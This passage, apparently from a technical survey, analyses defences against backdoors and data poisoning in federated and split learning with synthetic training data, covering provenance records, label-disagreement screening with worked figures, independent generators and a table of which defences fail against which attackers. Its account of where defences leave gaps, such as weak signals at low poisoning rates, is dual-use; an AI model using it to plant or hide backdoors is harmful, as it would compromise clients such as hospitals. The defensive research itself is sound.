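An operator who wants to avoid poisoned data needs to know where the data came from. For synthetic data, a provenance record could include the generator's name and version, the exact request and a fingerprint of every example. Li and colleagues imagine an attacker who changes the server's requests to a foundation model. If the attacker changes a request after it leaves the server, the server's own log shows nothing unusual. Comparing that log with a record of the received request, signed by the company that runs the model, would reveal the change.

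If the attacker has corrupted the software that writes the requests, the two records will match, and somebody will have to read the requests to notice the problem. Provenance also doesn't help if the generator itself is poisoned, because the record would correctly identify the source of the data without showing that the data is bad.

An operator could screen the examples themselves by checking a random sample by hand, and also by training a classifier on data from an independent generator and finding where its predictions differ from the labels. Suppose this classifier has no backdoor, is right 80% of the time in every class and spreads its errors evenly across the other classes. In the dataset above, the 2,800 pictures with the target label include 1,000 genuine ones and 1,800 poisoned ones. The classifier's predictions would differ from the labels on about 200 of the genuine pictures and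 1,760 of the poisoned ones, or 70% of the class, compared with only 20% in every other class.

At a poisoning rate of 1%, the signal is much weaker. Of the 1,090 pictures with the target label, 90 would be poisoned. The classifier would disagree with about 26% of the 1,090 labels, compared with 20% in other classes, and an operator might assume that the class is just harder to classify. But Li and colleagues' attack also worked poorly at low poisoning rates, so screening can be useful without finding every poisoned picture.

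The comparison depends on the two generators being independent. If the server sends both sets of requests through the same intermediary, one attacker could alter both. In the experiments by Li and colleagues and by Bi and Li, GPT-4 wrote descriptions for DALL-E, and OpenAI developed both models. Using two models in sequence does not provide an independent check, because a corrupted description also corrupts the picture.

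The operator could also use one generator for the starting model and another for distillation. An attacker who corrupted only the first generator could not then reinforce the backdoor in later rounds.

Clients could help with screening if the server shared its synthetic data. Ten thousand images of CIFAR-10's size take up about 31 megabytes uncompressed, which a hospital could easily download. Each client would need to check the images with a model trained only on its own data, because a model that started from the server's parameters might contain the backdoor and would then predict the same false labels.

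Screening the server's dataset and verifying its training are much stronger defences together than separately. A malicious server could show clients a clean dataset and train on a different one. A commitment to the dataset and a proof of training would let clients confirm that the server had used the data they inspected.

### Which threats each defence covers

The table assumes that each defence works as intended. "Untested" means that the experiments described here provide no direct measurement.

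| Defence | Who or what must be trustworthy | Malicious client | Malicious server | Poisoned server input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation caps (Bi and Li) | The server | Partly; 22–41% of attacks still succeeded | No | Yes, in image tests; 2–23% still succeeded |
| SplitGuard, Gradients Scrutinizer and SplitOut | The checking client | No | Partly; SplitOut detected an early backdoor, but later ones are untested and Dullahan leaves no trace in the gradients | No, if the server trains as agreed |
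| Pruning, fine-tuning and trigger search by a client | The client and its local data | Possibly, since the origin of the backdoor does not matter | Possibly in federated learning; in split learning, only with a copy of the server's layers | Possibly, under the same conditions |
| Cryptographic proof of training | The proof system and the agreed program | No | Yes for changes to the calculation; no for poisoned inputs chosen beforehand | No |
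| Secure hardware | The chip's manufacturer and the agreed program | No | As for cryptographic proof, if the hardware is secure | No |
| Provenance records and data screening | Whoever keeps the records and checks the data | No | Only if clients or an auditor check the data and the server proves that it used them | Partly; screening is untested against these attacks |
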